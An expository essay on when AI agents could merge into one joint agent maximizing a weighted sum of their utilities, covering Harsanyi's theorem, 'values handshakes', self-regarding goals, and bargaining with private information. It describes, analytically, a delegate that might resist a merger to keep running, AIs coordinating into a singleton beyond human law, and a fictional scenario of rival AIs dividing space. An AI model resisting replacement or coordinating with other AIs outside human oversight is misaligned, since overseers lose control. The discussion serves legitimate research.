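# Self-regarding values and private information as barriers to agents merging their utility functions

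## What it means for two agents to merge, and why they might

Two or more agents merge when they hand their resources to a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals. The idea comes from discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, where one program could in principle read another's code and two programs could write a third to replace them both. It draws on older work in economics and ethics on how a group should choose when its members want different things. Machine learning engineers use "merging" in a different sense, to mean averaging the parameters of two neural networks, which does not ensure that the resulting network pursues the goals of either original.

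The agent that results from a merger is called the joint agent. The agents that merge may act for themselves or for someone else. An AI agent that acts for one person or organization is called a delegate, and that person or organization is its principal.

### Ana, Ben and the basic terms

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a delegate. If the delegates stay separate, each can secure 40 units of some resource, such as money or computing time, for its principal. If they merge, the joint agent has 100 units to divide. A party's outside option is what it expects to get without a merger, here 40 each. The surplus is the merged total minus the sum of the outside options, or 100 − 80 = 20. Neither delegate has a reason to join unless it expects more than 40 for its principal. Splits of 50–50 and 58–42 both meet this condition, so both sides can gain from merging, but they prefer different splits.

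A utility function is a numerical scale of how much an agent wants each outcome, which can't be read off from amounts of a resource alone. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected value (each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, all added up). *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how the numbers come from gambles. If Ana's worst outcome is assigned 0 and her best 1, and she is indifferent between some middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, then the middling outcome has utility 0.7. The choice of endpoints is arbitrary, much as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying the whole scale by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the preferences it describes.

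A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. A joint agent that left 10 of the 100 units unspent would fail this test. Splits of 50–50 and 90–10 both pass it, although Ben would refuse the second because he does better alone. So a workable merger must be Pareto-optimal and also beat each party's outside option.

The weights are the numbers that say how much each party's utility counts in the joint agent's goal. The joint agent maximizes

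Ana's weight × Ana's utility + Ben's weight × Ben's utility.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities are each the square root of the amount they receive, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. With equal weights, the joint agent splits the 100 evenly. With a weight of 0.55 for Ana and 0.45 for Ben, it gives Ana just under 60, which leaves Ben barely above his outside option. Ana's weight can lie anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.55, because outside that range one of them would do better alone.

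If every unit matters as much as the last, maximizing the weighted sum gives Ana all 100 units whenever her weight is above one half. At exactly one half, the joint agent is indifferent to how the units are divided. The parties then have to settle the division in some other way, such as drawing lots for the weights. An even chance of getting everything is worth 50 to each of them in expectation.

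### Trade or merge

Much of the discussion started with a comparison to companies. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade or merge, and both options have overheads. Traders have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has information the other lacks. A merged company avoids some of these problems but takes on agency costs, the losses that arise because managers and staff have their own aims and the owners must monitor them.

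Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging costs them less. They can create a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no other aims, so it brings no ongoing agency costs. The original AIs only need to verify, while they build it, that it will optimize the function they agreed on, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The costs of trade between AIs stay the same.

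Ana's and Ben's delegates would still have to bargain once, over the weights, and that agreement would govern everything afterwards, so they would no longer haggle over each exchange. A merger therefore seems to remove some of the difficulties of trade and concentrate the rest at the start.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite itself to maximize the same combined utility function. This would work as well as a merger if somebody, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. Dai noticed that the process might then stop before all the minds are united, because when only two such groups are left, no third party remains to verify and enforce an agreement between them.

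Ten years later Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, named the idea the "values handshake", as many people now call it. The essay is a half-joking piece of theology for April Fools' Day, but the passage on handshakes can be read on its own, and the forum LessWrong quotes it as the definition of the term. Alexander imagined an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they went to war, each would risk annihilation and use up resources on arms, the winner might end up too weak to resist somebody else, and the loser might destroy everything as it was defeated. Fighting would also have little point if both could predict who would win.

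They could sign a treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thought that a merger would serve them better. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can rewrite themselves as one agent that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This agent would present a united front to outsiders, and it could use each resource for whatever it suits best. For example, suppose there are two regions of 100 tonnes each. A tonne yields three paperclips or one thumbtack in the first region, and one paperclip or three thumbtacks in the second. Two AIs that each take half of both regions make 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. A joint agent that uses the first region for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks makes 300 of each. The surplus in Ana and Ben's case could come from the same source, or from no longer spending resources on conflict and contracting.

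However, Alexander's 60–40 mix of goals may not produce both products. If matter is equally good for making either one, an agent that maximizes 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks makes only paperclips, just as the joint agent gave Ana all 100 units. To get a mixture, the founders have to write diminishing returns into the joint goal. Alternatively, they can draw lots, with a 60% chance that the new agent makes only paperclips and a 40% chance that it makes only thumbtacks. The lottery gives each side the same odds as the war, without the destruction.

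### Why a weighted sum

Dai and Alexander both took it for granted that the joint agent should add up the parties' utilities. One could imagine other rules, such as maximizing the product of the two utilities, or the utility of whichever party is worse off. The case for the sum rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved for a different purpose, the defence of utilitarian ethics. Applied to a merger, its assumptions are these:

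- Each party is rational in the sense of expected utility theory. It can compare any two options and its rankings do not run in circles. If it ranks one option between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to it as the middle one. And mixing the same chance of a third option into two others does not change which of them it prefers.
- The joint agent is rational in the same sense.
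- If every party is indifferent between two options, so is the joint agent. A stronger version adds that if one option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the joint agent prefers it.
- Everyone, the joint agent included, assigns the same probabilities.

The conclusion is that the joint agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, plus a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a derivation that needs almost no mathematics and also applies to Ana and Ben.

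1. Fix the scales. Ana's worst outcome counts 0 for her and her best counts 1, and likewise for Ben. On the joint agent's scale, 0 is the case where both get their worst outcome and 1 the case where both get their best.
2. Find the weights. The case where Ana gets her best outcome and Ben his worst lies somewhere between 0 and 1 on the joint scale. Call that number Ana's weight. Ben's weight is the number for the opposite case.
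3. Move one party at a time. Give Ana an outcome with utility 0.5 for her, and leave Ben at his worst. Ana is indifferent between this and an even chance of her best or worst outcome, and Ben gets the same either way. The joint agent must then be indifferent as well, so the case is worth 0.5 × Ana's weight. By the same reasoning, an outcome with utility 0.8 for Ben, with Ana at her worst, is worth 0.8 × Ben's weight.
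4. Compare two coin tosses. In toss A, heads gives Ana her 0.5 outcome and Ben his 0.8 outcome, and tails gives both their worst. In toss B, heads gives Ana her outcome and leaves Ben at his worst, and tails does the reverse. Under either toss Ana has an even chance of her outcome and Ben has an even chance of his. Both are indifferent, so the joint agent is too.

Toss A is worth half the value of giving Ana and Ben their outcomes together. Toss B is worth half of (0.5 × Ana's weight) plus half of (0.8 × Ben's weight). Since the two tosses are equally good, the value of giving both outcomes together is 0.5 × Ana's weight + 0.8 × Ben's weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that is 0.62. The same reasoning works for any other pair of utilities.

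Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, reaches the same result with a geometrical argument for why the joint agent's utility must be a sum of the parties' utilities. Suppose it had a component that was not a combination of the parties' utilities. One could then shift probability between outcomes along that component alone. The joint agent would care about the shift but no party would, which contradicts the assumption that the joint agent is indifferent whenever all the parties are. Hänni lists intelligent species that agree to pursue common goals among the cases to which the theorem might apply.

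The theorem is more convincing for mergers than for morals in at least one respect. In ethics, the unanimity condition is a moral principle that somebody might reject, but in a merger it is closer to a term of the contract, because rational founders have little reason to build an agent that passes over an option they would all prefer. But the theorem also assumes shared probabilities, which founders may not have. If Ben suspects that the coin favours heads, he prefers toss A to toss B, so the parties are no longer all indifferent between the tosses and the proof stops at step 4. Dai's definition of a merger already allowed for such disagreement, since a footnote has the joint agent combine the founders' priors (the probabilities they assign before they take their evidence into account) as well as their utilities.

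Harsanyi's original theorem assumed only the indifference condition, which permits negative weights. A joint agent that minimized the sum of everyone's utilities would satisfy it. The stronger unanimity condition excludes such an agent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point to an assumption that Harsanyi did not state until 1992, that any outcome for one person can go together with any outcome for the other. They find it harmless in ethics, because ethical theory may consider merely possible situations. Founders of a joint agent face actual situations, in which some goals cannot succeed together. The joint agent's utility is then still a weighted sum, but the weights may not be unique. If Ben always loses exactly what Ana gains, for example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 describe the same joint agent as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

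People have also objected to the rationality axioms, usually on grounds of fairness. If Ana and Ben count equally and want one indivisible prize equally, a weighted sum ranks giving it to Ana as high as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is better. A joint agent that agreed with them would violate the last rationality condition, the one about mixing in a third option, so the theorem would not apply to it.

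The theorem also does not determine the weights, or even require that Ana's satisfaction be comparable with Ben's. The weights act as an exchange rate between two scales with arbitrary units, so a weight of 0.6 means nothing until the parties have fixed the scales. If Ana's delegate doubles all her utilities and keeps the same weight, her influence doubles.

### Would AIs merge?

Dai concluded from the comparison with trade that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals, to get the most out of cooperation. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if those machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws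 among themselves, so working to preserve today's legal institutions for that purpose would probably be futile. He added that a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it functions, seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this property, so it would lose whatever competitive advantage merging brings.

Both consequences depend on merging being easy, which critics have doubted, most often because AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. A system may behave as though it maximized something, while whatever it maximizes is spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can write down. But the theorem does not require an explicit function. Hänni notes that having a utility function in the relevant sense is purely a condition on behaviour, so the agent need not contain one or even have the concept. A weighted sum that describes the ideal joint agent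 therefore exists as long as the founders choose coherently, though the lack of explicit utility functions is still a good reason to doubt that anyone could build that agent.

Dai replies that the AIs could merge without writing down their utility functions, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode them and optimizing a weighted average of the two outputs. To settle the weights, they would probably have to look inside those parts as well. If some AIs' values are too entangled with the rest of their networks to isolate, AIs with separable values and nearly the same intelligence should outcompete them by merging. Dai has also argued that self-improving AIs will probably end up with some stable, explicit representation of their values, because it protects them against drift and manipulation. Even AIs without one could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise.

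This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that AIs of the kind people build will be able to merge with the claim that competition will favour those that can. The new claim holds only if separable values reduce capability only a little, and Dai offers no evidence about this. In the 2008 post, he was cautious about treating every intelligence as an optimizer. He suggested that an AI might first pursue the goals that do not fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and that the argument would apply to its remaining goals.

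There are other reasons to doubt the prediction that AIs will merge into a singleton. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break an agreement and disappear more easily than a human can. AIs may also differ from one another far more than humans do, which would make them harder for each other to predict. The ability to coordinate presumably grows by degrees, so a world of AIs that merge at will may arrive gradually. These doubts don't refute the prediction, but they suggest treating it as a claim about very capable agents under favourable conditions.

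*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, also uses the idea of a merger. Two rival AIs, one American and one Chinese, form an entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, which the text compares to a corporate merger. Later these two and a third AI agree to divide the resources of space 50–25–25, and together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. The scenario was written to explore possibilities and is not evidence that AIs would behave this way. It also differs from Dai's model. The first alliance holds together because neither AI could seize power alone, and Consensus-1 upholds a division of resources and does not obviously maximize a weighted sum. Its designers still face a mild form of Dai's verification problem, because they are "fairly certain", but not entirely confident, that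 they have built the agreement into its goals.

### The steps of a merger

For Ana's and Ben's delegates to go from two agents to one, they have to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Restate each side's goals in a form that a joint agent can pursue.
2. Agree on the weights, and so on who gets how much of the surplus of 20.
3. Reconcile their beliefs, or find a way to act on beliefs that differ.
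4. Decide what to do about information that one side has and the other lacks.
5. Check that the goals each side has declared are its real ones.
6. Deal with whatever Ana and Ben themselves will not give up.

Being able to read each other's code removes one large obstacle to getting through this list, because a delegate can no longer claim that its outside option is worth 48 when it is worth 40, or claim a goal it does not have. But merging can still fail between honest agents. Ana may want above all to survive, and Ben may want above all to survive too. They would describe their goals in the same words, but the goals are different, and a joint agent is neither Ana nor Ben. Two honest delegates may also start from different probabilities, or one may know something that would hurt its principal if the other side learned it. And Ana may not want a joint agent to decide for her at all, even if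 it would give her 50 instead of 40.

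## Restating self-regarding goals so that a joint agent can pursue them

If Ana and Ben each want above all to survive, their goals have to be written in a form that a joint agent can interpret. The goals can't use the word "I", because the joint agent would take it to mean itself.

Such goals are self-regarding, meaning that they concern the holder's own welfare, resources or survival. They are also indexical, meaning that their content depends on who holds them, or on when or where. Only the indexical feature causes trouble at this step. If one delegate writes "Ana's welfare" and the other writes "Ben's welfare", the goals conflict over every unit that both principals could use, but a weighted sum can settle that conflict, as it did when the joint agent divided the 100 units. An indexical goal can't go into the sum as it stands, because "that I survive" has no fixed content until somebody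 holds it. A joint agent that maximized 0.5 × (I survive) + 0.5 × (I survive) would pursue only its own survival, which neither founder asked for.

A goal can also be indexical without being selfish. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Even if they are otherwise identical, they want different things if they live in different countries.

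### Putting a name in place of "I"

Philosophers have found that replacing "I" with a name or a description, the obvious remedy, leaves something out. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, tells how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry is making a mess would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". A longer description has the same defect. If he had believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher.

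The word "now" works the same way. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe it starts now. Perry's solution is to separate the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are all in the same state and will all check their carts, but they believe different things because each has a belief about himself. Similarly, when Ana and Ben both want to survive, they are in the same state, but Ana wants Ana to survive and Ben wants Ben to survive.

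Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point to desires. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Suppose both like their world as it is, and one then comes to want to be the god on the tallest mountain. He has a new desire, but there is no further fact that he wants to be true. Lewis concludes that the god wants to have a certain property, and that wanting the world to be a certain way is only a special case of this. He calls these attitudes *de se*, "about oneself". The utility functions in Harsanyi's theorem assign numbers to outcomes, normally understood as ways for the world to be, so they cannot represent the god's new desire.

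This is less damaging to mergers than it sounds. Perry needed the word "I" because he had to act on himself. A joint agent that wants Ana to survive only has to find her, much as Perry could have helped another shopper with a torn sack. It doesn't have to believe that it is Ana. Ana does have to know which person she is, so that she can specify whom the joint agent should protect. Lewis discusses an amnesiac called Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, who reads his own biography without recognizing himself. Lingens wants to get out. Suppose two men who both fit everything he knows about himself are lost in libraries, and only one of them escapes. Lingens can't say whether he likes that outcome until he knows which man he is. He could not write down whom a joint agent should rescue, although an agent that saw him speak could work it out. Two newly started copies of the same program might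 be in his position, but people and organizations hardly ever are.

Ana may still lose something when "I survive" becomes "Ana survives". *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, a paper on whether moral theories can take the first-person perspective into account, gives an example that suggests this. A well-off shopper learns that only one prize is left for her and the woman in the next queue, and she judges it better that the other woman gets it. Then she realizes that the other woman is her own reflection in a mirror. She valued the same event differently when she thought it was happening to a stranger. The paper calls outcomes "private" when an agent thinks of them in the first person, because nobody else can think of them in that way. It argues that their value therefore bears only on that agent's own choices.

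If that is right, the joint agent can only rank the public counterpart of what Ana wants. But the paper adds that this privacy is weaker than it may seem, because other people can understand that Mark drinks because he wants to quench his own thirst. And as long as Ana knows who she is and there is only one of her, a joint agent that brings about "Ana survives" also gives her what she means by "I survive".

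Philosophers still disagree about how important the indexical is. Critics complain that Lewis never explains what it is to ascribe a property to oneself. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he intended in 1979. Founders of a joint agent do not need to settle this dispute, because it is mainly about how Ana's thoughts lead to her actions.

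### Three designs for a selfish agent

Whether an agent would accept a name in place of "I" depends on how its selfishness works. Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, describes three possible designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, which maximizes the reward it expects to receive through its input channel.
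- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. It contains a detailed description of the agent, which the designer puts in at the start. Dai has in mind an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which tells it to carry out whatever policy looked best before it observed anything.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world but changes as the agent learns. It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

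Dai uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to test which of these agents are reflectively consistent, meaning that they would not want to rewrite themselves. Only the one with the fixed description passes. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, an agent that cares about its own future perceptions sees the payment as a pure loss. The agent that learns its selfishness has by then stopped caring about the version of itself that sees heads. Both refuse to pay, although before the toss both would have wanted to be agents that pay.

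Not everyone agrees that a rational agent should pay the mugger, so Dai also offers a case without a predictor. A machine is about to copy an egoist whose utility depends on its perceptions. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist regards both copies as its future selves, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. But the chooser will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the 1 unit. The original therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before the machine copies it.

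An agent whose goal uses a fixed description does not disagree with its later self in this way. If the description covers both copies, the original and the chooser both favour the 2 units. If it covers only one copy, they both favour whatever is best for that copy.

Dai expects that an agent of the learning kind would freeze its current values and so become an agent with a fixed description. A human might instead decide that it had been a mistake to let their concern narrow, and rewind to an earlier stage. If they rewound to before their first observation, they would not be selfish at all. Dai does not say which is right, but the choice matters in a merger. Ana would contribute "Ana's welfare" to the joint goal if she froze her values, but everyone's welfare if she rewound them completely, which would leave her much less to bargain over.

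Dai notes that humans don't have the second design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter on the post replied that pointing is enough, and compared the brain's pointer to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where some data begins in its storage. The number still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer, but it leads to something else if someone copies only the number to another computer. A merger copies the goals to another computer, so the founders have to write down what each "I" refers to before the transfer.

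Goals about an agent's own perceptions are the hardest to convert. Suppose Ben's delegate wants only high numbers on its own input channel. The founders could translate this as "high numbers arrive on channel C of machine M". The joint agent could satisfy that goal using few resources, by keeping the machine running and feeding it high numbers. But if the merger shuts the machine down, the perceptions the delegate cared about end, and the joint agent's own perceptions can't replace them.

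The delegate may not be able to assess the translation. Another commenter argued that AIXI can't find itself in the universe, because it models the universe as computable and AIXI itself is not computable. According to this commenter, computable versions have a similar problem, because they would have to be exponentially larger than themselves to model themselves. A third commenter objected that it makes no sense to ask what a mathematical definition understands. Even so, an agent that can't represent the machine it runs on can't tell whether "machine M" is a fair replacement for "I".

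### Copies, and other limits of names

"Ana's welfare" gives clear instructions while Ana has one body and one future. Suppose instead that Ana is a mind that runs on a computer, and that after the merger she splits into two, each of whom remembers being Ana. Philosophers call this fission. The joint agent has equal weights for Ana and Ben, and utility is the square root of the amount received, as before. It could treat the copies in several ways:

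- It could give each copy the full weight that Ana had. All three parties then get a third of the 100 units, so Ana's side has about 67 and Ben has 33.
- It could divide Ana's weight between the copies. Each of them then gets about 17, and Ben gets about 67.
- It could count the copies' combined holdings as Ana's. Ben then gets 50, and the copies have 50 between them.

Giving each copy full weight leaves Ben with less than his outside option of 40 and rewards Ana for copying herself again. Dividing the weight leaves Ana's side with a total of 33, which is also less than 40. Other rules are possible, such as counting only the copy in the original machine. The phrase "Ana's welfare" doesn't specify which rule to use, so the founders need to agree on one in advance.

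Armstrong shows that an agent's definition of selfishness affects its choices even in a simple bet. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, each in a separate, identical room. Without knowing how the coin landed, each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if it landed tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. For Sleeping Beauty, there are three cases: the coin lands heads and only she exists (probability 1/4), it lands heads and only Snow White exists (1/4), or it lands tails and both exist (1/2).

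If she is what Armstrong calls physically selfish, she cares nothing about the case where only Snow White exists. At a price of x pounds, her expected gain is

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

so she buys at any price below £2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person has the same mind as hers. Her expected gain is then

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

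and she buys only below £1/2. At a price of 60 pence, two agents who both want everything for themselves would do opposite things.

Armstrong's method, anthropic decision theory, avoids the disputed question of what probability someone in one of these rooms should assign to tails. It relies on the coin's ordinary probabilities, the agents' utilities and the fact that identical agents decide alike. For selfish agents, it needs the extra principle that agents whose possible joint decisions lead to the same utilities will make the same choice. Armstrong suggests that they could think of this as a deal that benefits them all. When the agents are not identical, the theory also needs an agreed way to divide the gains, which he does not supply.

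The same two definitions determine whether agents survive a merger. Suppose two AIs that act for themselves transfer all their information to a new AI and shut down. If they are physically selfish, both die. If they are psychologically selfish, each may regard the joint agent as its own continuation, and their conflicting survival goals become the same goal. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. This may not favour mergers, though, because an agent evaluates such a change by its current definition, and a physically selfish agent sees no value in a successor that merely remembers being it. Such an agent could insist that the joint agent keep the old hardware running, which would use up part of the surplus.

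Another proposal doesn't use names. A selfish utility function can be written as u(history, i), where the history is everything that happens and i marks which agent in it is "me". Fixing i at one agent gives an "uncentered" version that depends only on the history. The proposal adds up the uncentered versions for all the agents. In Dai's copying case, the total is 2 if the chooser gives and 1 if it takes, so an agent that maximizes the total gives, as the original wanted. If Ana and Ben each have the goal "that I survive", the total becomes "Ana survives" plus "Ben survives", which a joint agent can pursue.

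However, the sum gives Ana and Ben equal weights without any bargaining. It also counts somebody with ten copies ten times. And agents that use it are no longer selfish in the way they were, so they might reasonably hesitate to adopt it. The proposal makes most sense for copies that, unlike Ana and Ben, can't tell which of them they are, since none of them knows whom a different weighting would favour.

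### Why such agents have a reason to merge

Suppose both copies in Dai's case choose at the same time whether to take 1 unit for themselves or give 2 units to the other. Each is better off by 1 if it takes, whatever the other does. But if both take, they get 1 each, rather than the 2 they would each get if both gave, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same if the choosers are two delegates with the goals "Ana's welfare" and "Ben's welfare". Replacing "I" with names therefore does not remove the dilemma, which arises because the agents have different aims. Philosophers call aims that differ from agent to agent agent-relative.

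Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls theories that give people such aims "directly collectively self-defeating". By his definition, which Adams (1989) quotes, this means that if everyone successfully follows the theory, each person's aims are certain to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Parfit's examples include commuters who each travel faster by car, although all would travel faster if everyone took the bus, and fishermen who each gain by catching more from an overfished sea. The same thing happens when people are not selfish but each do what is better for their family or others they love. A delegate's loyalty to its principal has the same structure.

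Parfit's solutions include making the self-benefiting choice impossible, penalizing it, and having the group's members become more trustworthy or more altruistic. A merger makes the self-benefiting choice impossible, because no separate agents are left to make it. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the joint agent values giving in both directions at 2. It values only Ben giving, which leaves Ana with 3 and Ben with nothing, at 3w, and it values only Ana giving at 3(1 − w). It therefore gives in both directions as long as Ana's weight is between one third and two thirds.

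This reason to merge is stronger for large groups than for pairs. Parfit thinks two people can seldom know that they face a true prisoner's dilemma, because what one does now usually affects what the other does later. Two delegates that deal with each other repeatedly may well reach 2 units each without merging. Among thousands of agents, each one's choice has little effect on most of the others. Parfit considers conditional promises, in which each person cooperates if everyone else promises to, but notes that unanimity is hard to get in large groups. A merger of thousands would presumably have the same difficulty if it needed everyone to join.

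*Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) argues, against Parfit, that morality and all other interesting forms of normativity can defeat themselves in this way. If so, sharing a goal may not be enough. For example, two agents with the same goal may both go to the worse of two meeting places because each expects the other to go there. A single agent that controlled both would send them to the better one. This favours a full merger over Dai's alternative of separate minds that rewrite themselves to share one goal.

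### Whether delegates have the problem

A delegate that serves Ana already has a goal about a third person. One commenter on Dai's post observed that concern for a particular individual fits easily into a reflectively consistent agent, as long as the agent is not that individual. A joint agent can adopt the goal "serve Ana" unchanged, and Ana still exists after her delegate is gone. This avoids most of the difficulties with copies and perceptions, unless Ana herself can split.

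The wording of an instruction can still introduce an indexical. Suppose one company supplies both delegates and instructs each to "serve your user". They are like Armstrong's nationalists, with identical instructions and different aims. A joint agent that inherited the instruction would serve whoever counted as its own user, perhaps the first person to give it an order. This is easy to fix, because each delegate knows who its user is and can replace "your user" with the name. Similarly, "today" in "finish this today" needs to be replaced with the date.

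Training might also give a delegate wishes of its own, such as to keep running or to have Ana approve of it in particular. Once a joint agent has replaced the delegate, any approval it earns from Ana is for itself and doesn't satisfy the delegate's wish. Such a delegate would have a reason to resist a merger that was good for Ana. She would see this as a fault in the delegate and would have no reason to want the joint agent to inherit those wishes.

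The barrier therefore mainly affects agents that act on their own behalf. An AI that values only its own perceptions, or the continued running of one particular machine, may be unable to restate its goal without losing what it cares about. An AI that expects to copy itself can restate its goal only after deciding which copies count. When delegates merge on behalf of humans, the humans keep their own bodies and perceptions, so a name is usually enough to specify whose welfare the joint agent should promote. But a name does not help if Ana wants to outrank Ben or make her own decisions, because those goals are just as hard for a joint agent to accommodate when they are restated with her name.

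## Setting the weights when outside options are private

Once the founders have restated their goals, they have to agree on the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine. Among the weights that leave both founders better off than their outside options would, a higher weight for Ana is always better for her and worse for Ben. So they have to bargain, and the result will depend on what each believes about the other's outside options and preferences.

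Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana's delegate can persuade Ben's that she would get 55 on her own, Ben has to offer her at least 55. She can also overstate how intensely she wants things. If both utility scales run from 0 for no units to 1 for all 100, she can't double her numbers, but she can still lie about the utility of amounts in between. Suppose the weights are equal and each person's true utility is again the square root of the amount. If Ana claims that the hundredth unit matters as much to her as the first, the joint agent gives her 75 units instead of 50. Ben would refuse to merge on those terms, but a milder lie could bring Ana close to 60 and still leave him slightly better off than he would be alone.

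Delegates that can read each other completely can't lie to each other in this way. But an outside option depends mostly on facts outside the delegate, such as how much money its principal has in reserve or what a third party has offered. A principal who expects her delegate to be inspected can keep these facts from it. A party with a strong outside option may be able to prove it with evidence, but suppose for now that neither side can.

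### When lying pays

Suppose that each side's outside option is 40 with a probability of 60% or 55 with a probability of 40%, independently of the other's. Each side knows only its own. The merged total is still 100, and each unit now matters as much as the last. There are three cases:

- Both have 40 (probability 36%). A merger creates a surplus of 20.
- One has 40 and the other has 55 (48%). The surplus is 5.
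- Both have 55 (16%). They have 110 between them if they stay separate, so they should not merge.

An obvious rule is to ask each side to report its outside option. If both report 40, they merge and get 50 each. If only one reports 55, they merge, and that side gets 55 while the other gets 45. If both report 55, they stay separate. When both sides report honestly, they merge exactly when merging is worthwhile.

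However, a party with 40 does better by lying. If Ana reports 40 truthfully, she expects 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 48. If she claims 55, she expects 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49. By lying, she gains 5 if Ben has 40, which is more likely, and loses 5 if he has 55, because the merger then falls through. Ben can reason the same way. If both have 40 and claim 55, they lose the whole surplus of 20.

Dividing the total differently does not solve the problem. A party with 55 joins only if it expects at least 55, so a party with 40 that falsely claims 55 can expect at least 49. To make honesty worthwhile, a rule must therefore give Ana and Ben expectations of at least 49 each when they have 40, or 98 together. But they can share only 100 when both have 40, and when one has 55, at most 45 remains for the other, so their expectations add up to at most 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (45 + 45) = 96. No self-financing rule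 (one that needs no outside money) can therefore bring about every worthwhile merger. An outsider could fix this by paying 1 to each party that reports 40, at an expected cost of 1.2.

Without an outsider, the parties can make lying less attractive by sometimes staying separate when only one of them reports 55. If they abandon one in seven of these mergers, chosen at random, each party expects to gain as much from honesty as from lying. The expected surplus falls from 9.6 to about 9.26, a loss of less than 4%. But the parties must then stay separate even though both know that a merger would be worth 5 to them. If they expect to renegotiate and merge after all, lying again offers the larger expected gain.

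How bad the problem is depends on the numbers. If the stronger outside option were 52 instead of 55, a party whose outside option is 40 would expect 49.2 from being honest and 47.2 from lying, so the obvious rule would work.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

These examples allow only two possible outside options. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general result for values that can lie anywhere in a range. A seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only knows the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about their average gain. The theorem states that without a subsidy from outside, no trading procedure can have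 all of these properties:

- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Each party, whatever its value, expects to do at least as well as it would without trading.
- The object goes to the buyer whenever the buyer values it more, and stays with the seller whenever the seller does.

A merger resembles such a sale if Ana gives up control of her assets in return for a share of the proceeds. Her outside option corresponds to the seller's value, and the value of her assets when combined with Ben's corresponds to the buyer's value.

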